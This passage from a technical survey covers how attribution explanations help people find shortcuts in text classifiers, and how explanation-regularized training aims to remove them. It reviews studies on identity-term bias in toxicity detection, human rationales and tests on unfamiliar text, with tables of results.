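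To test whether the maps would help someone who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on X-rays without it. They conclude that these maps give a practitioner no usable warning. Yet the maps did differ. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. But a reader could not tell from the maps which differences indicated a problem.

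In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program could use such differences. For each of three marks planted on images of simple shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on the mark and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model by their explanations, using 70 models of each kind for training and the remaining 60 for testing. With attribution maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the mark, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time even on images from the marked class that lacked the mark. The explanations therefore contained information about the fault, often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier was trained on explanations from dozens of models with the same known fault, and a developer facing an unsuspected shortcut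 has no such examples.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, and only some of them knew that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Among those who did not know, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With one kind, which listed influential training images, the median rating of the normal model was also 3.

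Among those who did know, only the group shown concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. These scores measured how much the model relied on named concepts, one of which was the planted signal. Participants shown attribution maps still had a median of 3.

The tag is like a header word, since both sit in one place that a highlight can mark. The blurred background is closer to a writing style that runs through a whole text. Neither attribution maps nor concept scores reliably revealed the blur, even in tests specifically for it.

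### What readers make of the highlights

Text might be easier to judge than images, because a highlighted word already has a meaning. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested how well people use such highlights. They trained a good and a poor version of the same neural network and showed people texts that both versions had put in the same class. Each version's explanation highlighted up to three words or phrases, and people had to say which version was more reasonable. Correct answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, wrong answers scored -1 or -0.5 in the same way, and no preference scored 0. They compared nine explanation methods, two of which highlighted words or phrases at random.

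For Amazon product reviews, the best method scored 0.07 on average and random highlighting scored 0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three crowd workers answered each question, and their agreement was only slightly above chance. The two versions of the classifier differed substantially in quality, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81.

A second test used abstracts of scientific papers, and its participants were mostly students and graduates in the relevant fields. The poor version had been trained on only one narrow topic per field, such as quantum physics for all of physics. The best method scored 0.12, the same as 56 correct answers out of 100 if every participant was confident. On texts that both versions had classified correctly, it scored 0.24. The tests with reviews had 367 participants, and those with abstracts had 121.

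Neither poor model had a planted shortcut, and the one for reviews had just not been trained for long enough. A word like "posting" may stand out more than the vague phrases highlighted for an undertrained model. Still, factors unrelated to the model's quality affected people's preferences. When two explanations made about equal sense, people favoured the one with more highlighted phrases, and some rated an explanation lower because a highlight ran across the end of a sentence.

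In another of their tests, people saw only the highlighted words and guessed the label. LIME scored 0.69 on the reviews, although it had scored −0.02 at exposing the poor version of the classifier. It also scored 0.64 on reviews the classifier had got wrong, where a guess counted as right if it matched the classifier's mistaken label. The highlighted words can therefore make a wrong prediction look sensible, which hinders someone looking for a fault.

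Showing similar training examples is an alternative to highlighting. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed handwritten Kannada digits to 98 people who did not know the script. Each digit came with a predicted label and three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the images that the network treated as most similar to the digit. The other saw images chosen because they resembled a typical member of the class in the regions that matter most for recognising it. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated the wrong predictions 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for the first group, and the two groups rated correct predictions almost identically. The second group also judged more of the predictions accurately (70%, compared with 65%) and took less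 time per digit (about 13 seconds, compared with 16).

Typical examples help people spot a misread digit because it looks different from them. They don't expose a shortcut that leads to the right label, since typical atheist posts, for example, would also contain "posting". Examples may also suit text less well. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey cites a 2009 study by Stumpf and colleagues in which people found keywords and rules easier to understand than similar training examples.

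Highlighted keywords are hard to judge when the reader doesn't know which words should matter. Genuine and fake product reviews use similar words, so few highlights look either right or wrong. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then had ChatGPT write explanations based on the cues they mentioned, such as emotional tone and the reviewer's credibility. They report that 166 online shoppers compared these with highlighted words on six reviews and found the written explanations easier to understand, more trustworthy and more persuasive. But ChatGPT also classified the reviews itself, while the highlights came from a different classifier, and the prompt was designed to mirror how people reason rather than how the model does. The written explanations might therefore reveal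 nothing about which words the other classifier relied on.

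## Penalising reliance on identity terms during training

Once someone knows which words a classifier should ignore, the developer can use explanation regularization to write that complaint into the training objective. For a list of unwanted words, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i \in S(x)} \bigl(a_i(x;\theta) - t_i\bigr)^2 .$$

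Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and $D$ is the set of training texts. $S(x)$ is the set of listed words in text $x$, $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ under the current parameters, and $t_i$ is its target attribution, which is zero for a word that should not affect the prediction. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for wrong attributions relative to the penalty for wrong labels. In the toy newsgroup classifier, "posting" has an attribution of 2.0 and a target of zero, so every post that contains it adds $4\lambda$ to the loss.

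Deleting a header word like "posting" would work nearly as well as penalising the classifier's reliance on it. Identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", are harder to handle. Abusive comments often name the group they attack, so a toxicity classifier may learn to treat the name itself as abuse and flag harmless comments that contain it. But the classifier may need the name to recognise an attack on the group.

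### A target of zero for "gay"

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a small neural network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

They then trained the network again with integrated gradients as $a_i$ and a target of zero for each identity term on their list, with no penalty on other words. They repeatedly multiplied $\lambda$ by ten and kept one million, the value with the best F1 on validation data. The two sentences now scored 0.141 and 0.144.

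The table compares the penalty with ordinary training and two simpler remedies. One gives every comment with an identity term ten times the weight in training. The other replaces all identity terms with the same placeholder. The last two rows use sentences made by inserting each identity term into templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" (harmless) and "I hate ___" (toxic). AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

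| | Ordinary training | Extra weight | Placeholder | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all test comments | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1, comments with identity terms | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| False positives among those comments | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| False negatives among those comments | 5.7% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
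| False-positive gap, template sentences | 2.77 | 2.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The placeholder necessarily closes the gap, because the classifier receives the same input whichever group the sentence names, but the classifier also misses more toxic comments. The penalty closes the gap almost as completely without lowering F1. The benefit is much smaller on real comments than on the templates, with false positives falling from 1.1% to 0.8%. Liu and Avci caution that the templates may carry the biases of the people who wrote them.

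They also concede that a target of zero makes the classifier disregard an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. The method also lengthened training from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser approximation of integrated gradients. Training a finished model for two more passes with the penalty corrected most of its bias, but left its F1 slightly below that of ordinary training.

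The same loss can also increase attributions. Setting the target to one for known toxic words made the classifier perform much better when it had only 1% or 5% of the training data. A simple rule that flagged any comment containing one of those words did even better until the networks had more training data.

### Sparing the combinations

Whether a comment is hateful often depends on what it says about a group, so the name matters in combination with other words. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, wanted to penalise a name's effect on its own while leaving those combinations alone. They measured the importance of a word $w$ as

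$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the text with $w$ masked. Masking a word and recording the change is called occlusion. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}$ means that they repeat this with different words around $w$, supplied by a language model, and average the results. The penalty is $\alpha \sum_w \phi(w)^2$ over the listed names, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$ and a target of zero.

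Sampling matters when a word's effect depends on its context. Suppose a group's name adds 3 to the score next to an insult and nothing elsewhere, which is roughly the desired behaviour. In a hateful post, plain occlusion measures an effect of 3 and gives a penalty of $9\alpha$, even though the name should raise the score there. If only one in ten sampled contexts contains an insult, the average effect is 0.3 and the penalty is $0.09\alpha$. A name that adds 3 in every context still receives the full $9\alpha$ penalty.

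Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They took 25 group names from the words that a simpler linear classifier weighted most heavily. To count false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the names and assumed that they contained no hate speech outside quotations. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

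| Training on Gab posts | F1 on Gab test posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 0.68 | 22.2% |
| Names removed from all posts | 0.63 | 10.2% |
| Plain occlusion penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.64 | 10.6% |
| Sampled-context penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 16.8% |
| Sampled-context penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.67 | 9.9% |

A classifier can do better on a test set with no hateful articles just by flagging less, so the F1 column matters as much as the other. The stronger penalty matched the effect of deleting the names, and the classifier still found 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% after deletion. This penalty lowered F1 by about 0.01, which is less than the variation between runs. The weaker penalty did not lower F1 but left most of the false positives in place.

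When trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, BERT produced fewer false positives to begin with. It wrongly flagged 7.7% of the articles without correction and 4.6% with the stronger penalty, while F1 stayed at about 0.55. The penalty made each training pass through the Gab posts take about four times as long.

### Splitting the network's output

Penalising integrated gradients is slow because the attribution is itself made of gradients, and training then needs gradients of those. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition instead. It picks a set of words $S$ and splits the output of each layer of the network into a part that comes from $S$ and a remainder. Both parts pass forward to the next layer, until the final score is the sum

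$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x).$$

The penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta_S$, converted to a probability scale, and its target. Since $S$ can contain several words, a person can also object to a phrase.

For their text experiment, they planted shortcuts in sentences from film reviews and trained an LSTM on them. In the first version, every positive sentence contained "text" and every negative one "video". In the second, the articles "the" and "a" indicated the label. In the third, the pronouns "she" and "he" did, but they appeared in only about 2% of the training sentences. The table shows accuracy on test sentences without the planted association. For the third version, it covers only sentences that contain one of the pronouns.

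| Planted words | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" and "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" and "he" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The penalty clearly weakens the shortcuts, but it was compared only with an unpenalised network. Deleting the six planted words might have worked as well. The method also suits some networks better than others. A supplement to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which presents a rival penalty, points out that contextual decomposition needs its own rules for each type of layer and may be hard or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include BERT.

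### How a proxy escapes the penalty

A penalty on one word can leave the bias intact if another word carries the same information. Take a toxicity classifier that adds up word weights, with $w_1$ for "Muslim" and $w_2$ for "mosque", and suppose the two words occur in exactly the same training comments. Each of those comments scores $w_1 + w_2$ plus a contribution $r$ from its other words. The task loss therefore depends on the two weights only through their sum $W = w_1 + w_2$. If $n$ comments contain the pair, training with a penalty on "Muslim" minimises

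$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(W) + \lambda n w_1^2 .$$

The loss is lowest when $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2$ equals whatever value of $W$ suits the task best. This makes the second term zero without changing the first. It holds for every positive $\lambda$, so a heavier penalty doesn't help.

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "Muslim" and "mosque" a weight of 1 each before the penalty, and weights of 0 and 2 afterwards. A comment containing both words scores 2 either way. The score for "I am Muslim" falls from 1 to 0, as intended, but the score for the harmless comment "The mosque opens at noon" rises from 1 to 2. A test using templates that insert only identity terms would miss this rise, and the penalty would appear completely successful.

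Several changes would block this escape:

- **Separating the words in the data.** A harmless training comment with "mosque" and without "Muslim" contributes a loss that depends on $w_2$ alone, so a high $w_2$ now costs something.
- **Listing both words.** The penalty becomes $\lambda n (w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is zero only when both weights are. A third word that always accompanies them, perhaps "imam", would reopen the gap.
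- **Penalising the pair.** Contextual decomposition can charge for the joint contribution $w_1 + w_2$. Weights of 5 and −5 would also satisfy that penalty, and each would do damage in a comment where its word occurs alone, so the single words need penalties too.

All three depend on someone thinking of "mosque". Someone might notice it by checking the explanations again after retraining, much as people in the crowd experiment struck out words over several rounds. Many training procedures also include a general penalty on large weights, which doesn't require anyone to identify the word but only dampens the effect. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 4 for weights of 0 and 2 but only 2 for two weights of 1, so it favours spreading weight across two words over putting it all on one.

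Real words rarely appear in exactly the same texts, and the available evidence is mixed. "Mosques" was not among the 25 identity terms that Kennedy and colleagues penalised. It was the fourth most important word for BERT's hate predictions on Gab before the penalty and dropped 260 places afterwards, the opposite of what the derivation predicts. One likely reason is that BERT represents related words similarly, so a correction to "Muslim" carries over to "mosques", whereas the weights in the toy case can move separately. Some of the words that gained importance, such as "poisoned" and "blamed", make sense as signs of hate, but others, such as "stayed" and "ought", don't.

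Eliminating a model's reliance on an identity attribute isn't always the right target, even when that attribute should not count against anyone. The evidence for this comes from data without text. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on court records to predict who would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network left the rates at 44% and 23%, because other attributes, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. They then pushed the network to give race more importance, so that it could learn how race relates to the other attributes. This narrowed the gap, with rates of 39% and 20%.

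### Doing without a list

Leaving an identity term off the list is an easier mistake to make than overlooking a proxy. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) applied the sampled-context penalty to a set of tweets labelled for misogyny, once with the full list and once without "woman" and "women". They compared this penalty with one that needs no list.

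Their penalty acts on attention, the mechanism by which each layer of BERT rebuilds its representation of a word as a mixture of all the words in the text. If $a_{ij}$ is the share that word $j$ contributes to word $i$, the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

is low when a few words dominate the mixture and high when many contribute. In a four-word text, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, and four equal shares give 1.39. Training subtracts $\alpha \sum_\ell H^\ell$ from the loss, where $H^\ell$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$, so the model gains by drawing on more context for every word.

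| Misogyny in English tweets | AUC on template sentences | F1 for misogyny in real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Penalty with full list | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Penalty without "woman" and "women" | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| List-free attention penalty | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The list-based penalty was worse than no correction when the two words were missing from the list. Even with the full list, it lowered F1 by 0.10, far more than on the Gab posts, so the small drop that Kennedy and colleagues found doesn't hold for every collection. The results of the list-based penalty also varied more from run to run.

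The list-free penalty doesn't solve the problem either. On Italian tweets, its AUC on template sentences was 0.49, no better than guessing, and the other methods did no better. The penalty applies equally to words that deserve close attention and words that don't, and a model can attend to a whole sentence and still let the word "Muslim" bias its prediction.

No one gives feedback in this method, so on its own it isn't human debugging, but it can supply candidate words for people to judge. Attanasio and colleagues ranked the words in an ordinarily trained model by their average entropy, and the ten lowest for the English tweets included "girls", "stupid" and "trying". Someone still has to decide which of these are faults, and they warn that the ranking may omit important terms.

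### Training on the words people mark

Most recent work on hate speech instead trains the model to rely more on the words that annotators mark as justifying a label, called a human rationale. This takes much more labour than listing 25 names. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2007 study in which annotators took twice as long when they marked words as well as choosing a label.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The penalty is the mean squared difference between BERT's attention and a mask that has a one for each word that at least half of the annotators marked. The table compares the results with published figures for ordinary BERT, and higher is better in every row.

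| Measure | BERT | BERT with aligned attention |
|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over the three labels | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Overlap of highlighted and marked words | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Ranking of marked above unmarked words | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Loss of confidence when highlighted words are masked | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| AUC, toxic against normal posts that name a group | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| AUC, normal posts that name a group against toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
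| AUC, toxic posts that name a group against normal posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |

The overlap with human rationales quadrupled, but the score in the second-to-last row, which reflects false alarms on harmless mentions of a group, barely changed. The design of the penalty may explain this. For a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes, the annotators marked "refugees" among the reasons. Training therefore pushes the model to attend to the group's name in hateful posts, and because the penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts, it does not constrain attention in harmless ones. The score in the last row improved, which is consistent with the model getting better at spotting attacks on named groups.

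It is also unclear how much the model's decisions changed. The penalty acted on one of BERT's 144 attention heads. As Eilertsen and colleagues raised the penalty's strength from zero to 100, the overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while F1 stayed about the same and the AUC among posts that name a group stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. Training may have changed the explanation more than the reasoning behind the label, and the slightly smaller loss of confidence in the table supports this reading. The narrow AUC range also suggests that the shortfall against published BERT on that measure comes from other differences in training.

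The result also depends on the choice of score. Overlap improved greatly in this experiment, but the ranking of marked words got slightly worse. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.01 between the two scores on HateXplain, so a large gain in one can't be used to predict a change in the other.

Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, asked experts to mark the words that express a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or disloyalty, in 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments. They hoped moral content would be a more reliable signal than offensive vocabulary, which varies between cultures. Aligning the model's attention with these words raised F1 by 0.008 and overlap by 0.074, and fairness between groups stayed stable. Masking the highlighted words affected predictions slightly less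 than before alignment.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, ask whether explanations match human rationales equally well for posts about different groups. They train a RoBERTa model to classify each post, predict which words annotators marked, and prevent a second classifier (the adversary) from guessing the targeted group from the model's internal representation of the post. They report a substantially smaller gap between groups in how well attributions match rationales.

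An adversary can in principle detect "mosque" without anyone putting it on a word list, because it can use any trace of the group in the summary to guess which group a post concerns. This method needs training posts labelled with the group they concern, and it may remove some information that is useful for recognising hate. When Talukdar and colleagues strengthened the adversary, the gap between groups shrank further and F1 fell modestly.

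## Whether aligned explanations lead to better results on new text

Training that brings a model's attributions closer to human rationales can have three separate effects: more sensible-looking explanations, higher accuracy on text from the training source, and higher accuracy on text from other sources. Someone trying to remove a shortcut mainly wants the third. Researchers call an attribution plausible if it highlights the words a person would highlight, and attributions can become more plausible while the model's predictions stay the same.

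Suppose the toy newsgroup classifier has two layers. The first can move a word's score to another word's position, and the second adds up the scores at the positions it attends to. The explanation shows only where the second layer attends. For the atheist's post with "posting" (2.0) and "evidence" (0.8), the explanation highlights both words. Someone objects to "posting", and the developer retrains with a penalty on attention to that word.

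The classifier can satisfy the penalty by having its first layer move the 2.0 from "posting" to the position of "evidence", which then holds 2.8. The second layer attends only to that position, so the total is still 2.8. In the Christian's post, the 2.0 moves to "church", which then holds 0.5, so the classifier still mislabels the post as atheism. The explanations no longer show "posting", but the classifier gives every text the same score as before.

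### Testing on other datasets

Most early studies of explanation regularization measured accuracy on familiar text. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, set out three kinds of test for unfamiliar text:

- Unseen datasets contain real texts for the same task from another source.
- Contrast sets contain test examples that people or programs have altered slightly, for instance by changing "big dog" to "small dog". A model gets credit for consistency only if it classifies the original and all its altered versions correctly.
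- Functional tests contain sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

The main experiments covered two tasks and six datasets. The sentiment experiments used short film reviews (SST) for training and Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies) for testing. The sentence-pair experiments, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, used e-SNLI for training and MNLI for testing. The contrast sets and functional tests came from other collections. The model was BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts, and each result is an average of three training runs.

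They compared three sources of attributions: gradient times input, the attention in the last layer, and a separate module trained to predict the human rationale. They also compared six ways of measuring the distance between attributions and human rationales. Mean absolute error is one of the simplest. The order loss is more lenient and asks only that every marked word outrank every unmarked one:

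$$\sum_{i\ \mathrm{marked}} \left(\min\left(\frac{a_i}{\max_{j\ \mathrm{unmarked}} a_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right)^2 .$$

If two marked words have attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 and the highest attribution among unmarked words is 0.4, the first marked word adds nothing to the loss and the second adds $(0.75 - 1)^2$, or about 0.06.

The table shows some of the combinations, with accuracy for sentiment and F1 for sentence pairs, both in percent.

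| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient times input, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
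| Learned module, squared error | 93.8 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 47.0 |

On familiar text, Joshi and colleagues report no significant gain for any combination, although the e-SNLI score rose by almost 3 points with some combinations. On unfamiliar text, the results range from a gain of 9 points on MNLI to a drop of 15 on Movies, where one version of the learned module scored 74.7. The order loss gave the best result on MNLI and one of the worst on Movies. A developer could not tell from the SST scores alone which penalties help and which do harm.

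The large gain on Movies is also less certain than it looks, because the accuracy of the model without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across its three runs, which is larger than the gain.

On the contrast set of film reviews, gradient times input with absolute error raised consistency, the share of groups in which the model got every example right, from 73.9% to 81.5%. On sentence pairs, the order loss raised accuracy on the altered pairs from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency fell from 16.8% to 16.2%. On functional tests, penalties on gradient times input lowered the average failure rate, penalties on attention had mixed effects, and the learned module made results worse.

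### How much feedback, and of what kind

Marking words in every training text is slow, so Joshi and colleagues also tried a single word list for the whole task. They merged two published sentiment dictionaries into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases and treated every listed word in a review as marked. With gradient times input and absolute error, the list did as well on unseen datasets as separate rationales for each sentence (95.8% against 95.5% on Movies) and slightly better on the contrast set. But on functional tests, only one of the penalties beat ordinary training when used with the list.

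Adding more rationales did not reliably improve the results. When Joshi and colleagues chose the sentences with rationales at random, accuracy on Movies went as follows:

| Share of training sentences with rationales | Accuracy on Movies |
|---|---|
| None | 89.8% |
| 5% | 92.4% |
| 15% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 89.8% |
| All | 95.5% |

Choosing sentences in which no word stood out in the original model's attributions worked better. With that rule, using 5% of the rationales gave 96.5% accuracy on Movies, but using 50% gave 93.5%. Choosing the half of the sentences the model was least confident about reduced accuracy to 76.7%.

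They also estimated how long the feedback takes by timing 178 crowd workers. Labelling a sentence took about 141 seconds on average, and marking words in a sentence with a known label took about 110. They conclude that 30 minutes of marking improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. Thirty minutes is enough to mark only 16 sentences in a training set of 1,000, so the content of those 16 rationales seems unlikely to explain the gain. On the contrast set, consistency was 71.6% after a day of labelling and 71.8% without it, so matching a day of labelling there took little or no improvement. After 48 hours, labelling was ahead, at 77.1% compared with 73.4% for marking words.

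None of this work tested a full debugging loop. The sentiment rationales came from existing ratings of phrases rather than from people's feedback on the model's explanations.

### A tool for the whole loop

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) builds the loop into a single program with a web interface. The user loads a trained model and its training texts, and the program computes gradient-based attributions. It can show these for one text at a time or as a list of words ranked by average importance. The user clicks a word to remove or emphasize it, which sets its target attribution to zero or one. The program then retrains the model with a penalty for missing these targets and lets the user download the corrected model.

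The one-text view shows only texts that the model classified correctly, because the attributions explain the predicted label and the user is supposed to judge reasons for the correct label. In the toy example, a user would see the atheist's post but not the Christian's post, which the model misclassified. This approach works for shortcuts like "posting", which usually lead to the correct label.

For sentiment, Lee and colleagues again trained on SST. With absolute error, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.0% on SST, from 89.1% to 92.3% on Amazon, from 89.0% to 94.4% on Yelp and from 82.0% to 94.0% on Movies. With squared error, accuracy reached 94.5% on Movies but fell slightly on Amazon. They claim gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain in their accuracy tables is 12.5 percentage points, on Movies with squared error.

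These figures come from simulated user feedback. The sentiment experiment used existing rationales in place of clicks, and an experiment on hate speech used a published list of group names. Lee and colleagues had two graduate students use the interface, but only to time them. The students took about 60 seconds per text, compared with 110 when they marked words without seeing the model's explanation. The tool therefore seems faster, but the test didn't show whether people using it would find the right faults.

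The hate speech results are much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested six versions of the penalty on three unseen collections, for 18 comparisons with ordinary training. Accuracy rose in ten and fell in eight, and no version improved accuracy on all three collections.

Joshi and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also measured the gap in false-positive rates between groups. Four of their five losses widened the gap on all three collections, including the one they trained on. Only the order loss narrowed it. On posts from Gab, it cut the gap from 1.09 to 0.59 and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%.

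The earlier successes with identity terms used different targets, so this result may not contradict them. Liu and Avci penalised attributions only for words on their list. Joshi and colleagues also gave every other word a target of one, so most of their losses pushed up the importance of words such as "the". The order loss only requires the other words to outrank the group names, which may be why it did better.

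### The gains with more training runs

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the sentiment experiment with the same type of model but 15 training runs instead of three. The table compares the three studies on Movies, all using absolute error. Ferreira and colleagues report F1 scores, while the other two studies report accuracy.

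| Study | Training runs | No penalty | Penalty on gradient-based attributions | Penalty on attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | not stated | 82.0 | 94.0 | not tested |
| Joshi and colleagues | 3 | 89.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 15 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The gain from penalising gradient-based attributions shrinks from 12 points to about 6 and then almost to nothing. Much of the difference comes from the models without a penalty, which did better in the study with 15 runs. Ferreira and colleagues found that a few bad runs pulled down the average for ordinary training, and that the penalty made such runs less common. That is useful because a developer may train a model only once, but it is not the same as improving a typical model.

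They then asked whether the penalised models relied more on the words people had marked. They scored plausibility from 0 to 100 by how well an attribution ranks marked words above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance. They computed attributions with the method used in the training penalty and with others, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers. They trained some models with ordinary regularization and others under a constraint that forced the explanation loss close to its minimum. The last column averages the F1 scores on the four unseen datasets.

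| Training | Plausibility, penalised method | Plausibility, DecompX | F1, SST | F1, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 for last-layer attention, 27.9 for all layers | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Constraint on last-layer attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constraint on attention in all layers | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

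A penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of that attention but did not change that of DecompX explanations. Ferreira and colleagues examined the model layer by layer and found that plausibility had improved only at the top. The two-layer toy classifier behaves the same way. Lower layers can mix information from unmarked words into the positions of marked ones, and last-layer attention doesn't reveal this mixing.

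A constraint on attention in all layers is harder to satisfy this way, and it did make the model rely more on the marked words according to every method tried. But it also made the model worse on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Across individual runs, neither plausibility nor F1 on SST predicted F1 on the unseen datasets. Greater reliance on the marked words therefore can't explain the small gain on new text. The study covers only sentiment and one pretrained model, so the results might differ on a task with a stronger shortcut.

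### When human rationales contain what the model needs

Relying on the marked words can hurt results if those words are not enough for the task. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied this with three datasets in which a model judges a statement against a text. MultiRC has questions about passages that are typically a few hundred words long, FEVER has claims to be checked against Wikipedia, and e-SNLI has sentence pairs. The researchers trained BERT normally, then tested it on only the statement and the human rationale.

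They also trained two-part models, with an extractor that learns to pick out the rationale and a predictor that labels the text from what the extractor picks. The table gives accuracy in percent on text from the same source as the training data.

| | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| The same BERT with only the human rationale | 73.9 | 89.4 | 73.9 |
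| Two-part model trained on rationales | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best modified two-part model | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

Hiding the rest of the passage helped on MultiRC because the passages are long and mostly irrelevant to the question. It hurt a lot on e-SNLI, partly because a few isolated words from a short sentence look very different from the text BERT was trained on.

Carton and colleagues then tested damaged versions of the MultiRC rationales. Dropping about 40% of the marked words at random eliminated the advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did far less harm. On the other two collections, the rationales had to keep more than 90% of their words to retain the advantage. One example shows why omissions do more harm. A passage says that Susan called all her friends and that she has five, and the question is how many people she called. Without the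 word "five", the model can't recover the answer, whereas an extra sentence about thank-you cards only adds irrelevant text.

The same asymmetry should matter for explanation regularization when every unmarked word has a target of zero. If a person forgets to mark a word needed for the task, training pushes the model to ignore it.

The best modified models drew on Carton and colleagues' findings. On MultiRC, the extractor was penalized five times as heavily for missing a marked word as for including an unmarked one, and it selected whole sentences rather than single words. The predictor still saw the entire text, with the selected parts tagged as important, so the extractor's mistakes could not hide any of it. This raised accuracy by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER. The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. These results are the best of 72 combinations of settings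 (36 for e-SNLI), so part of the gain may come from choosing the best result. Ignoring rationales that led BERT to the wrong answer made no difference or lowered accuracy.

### Other tasks and newer models

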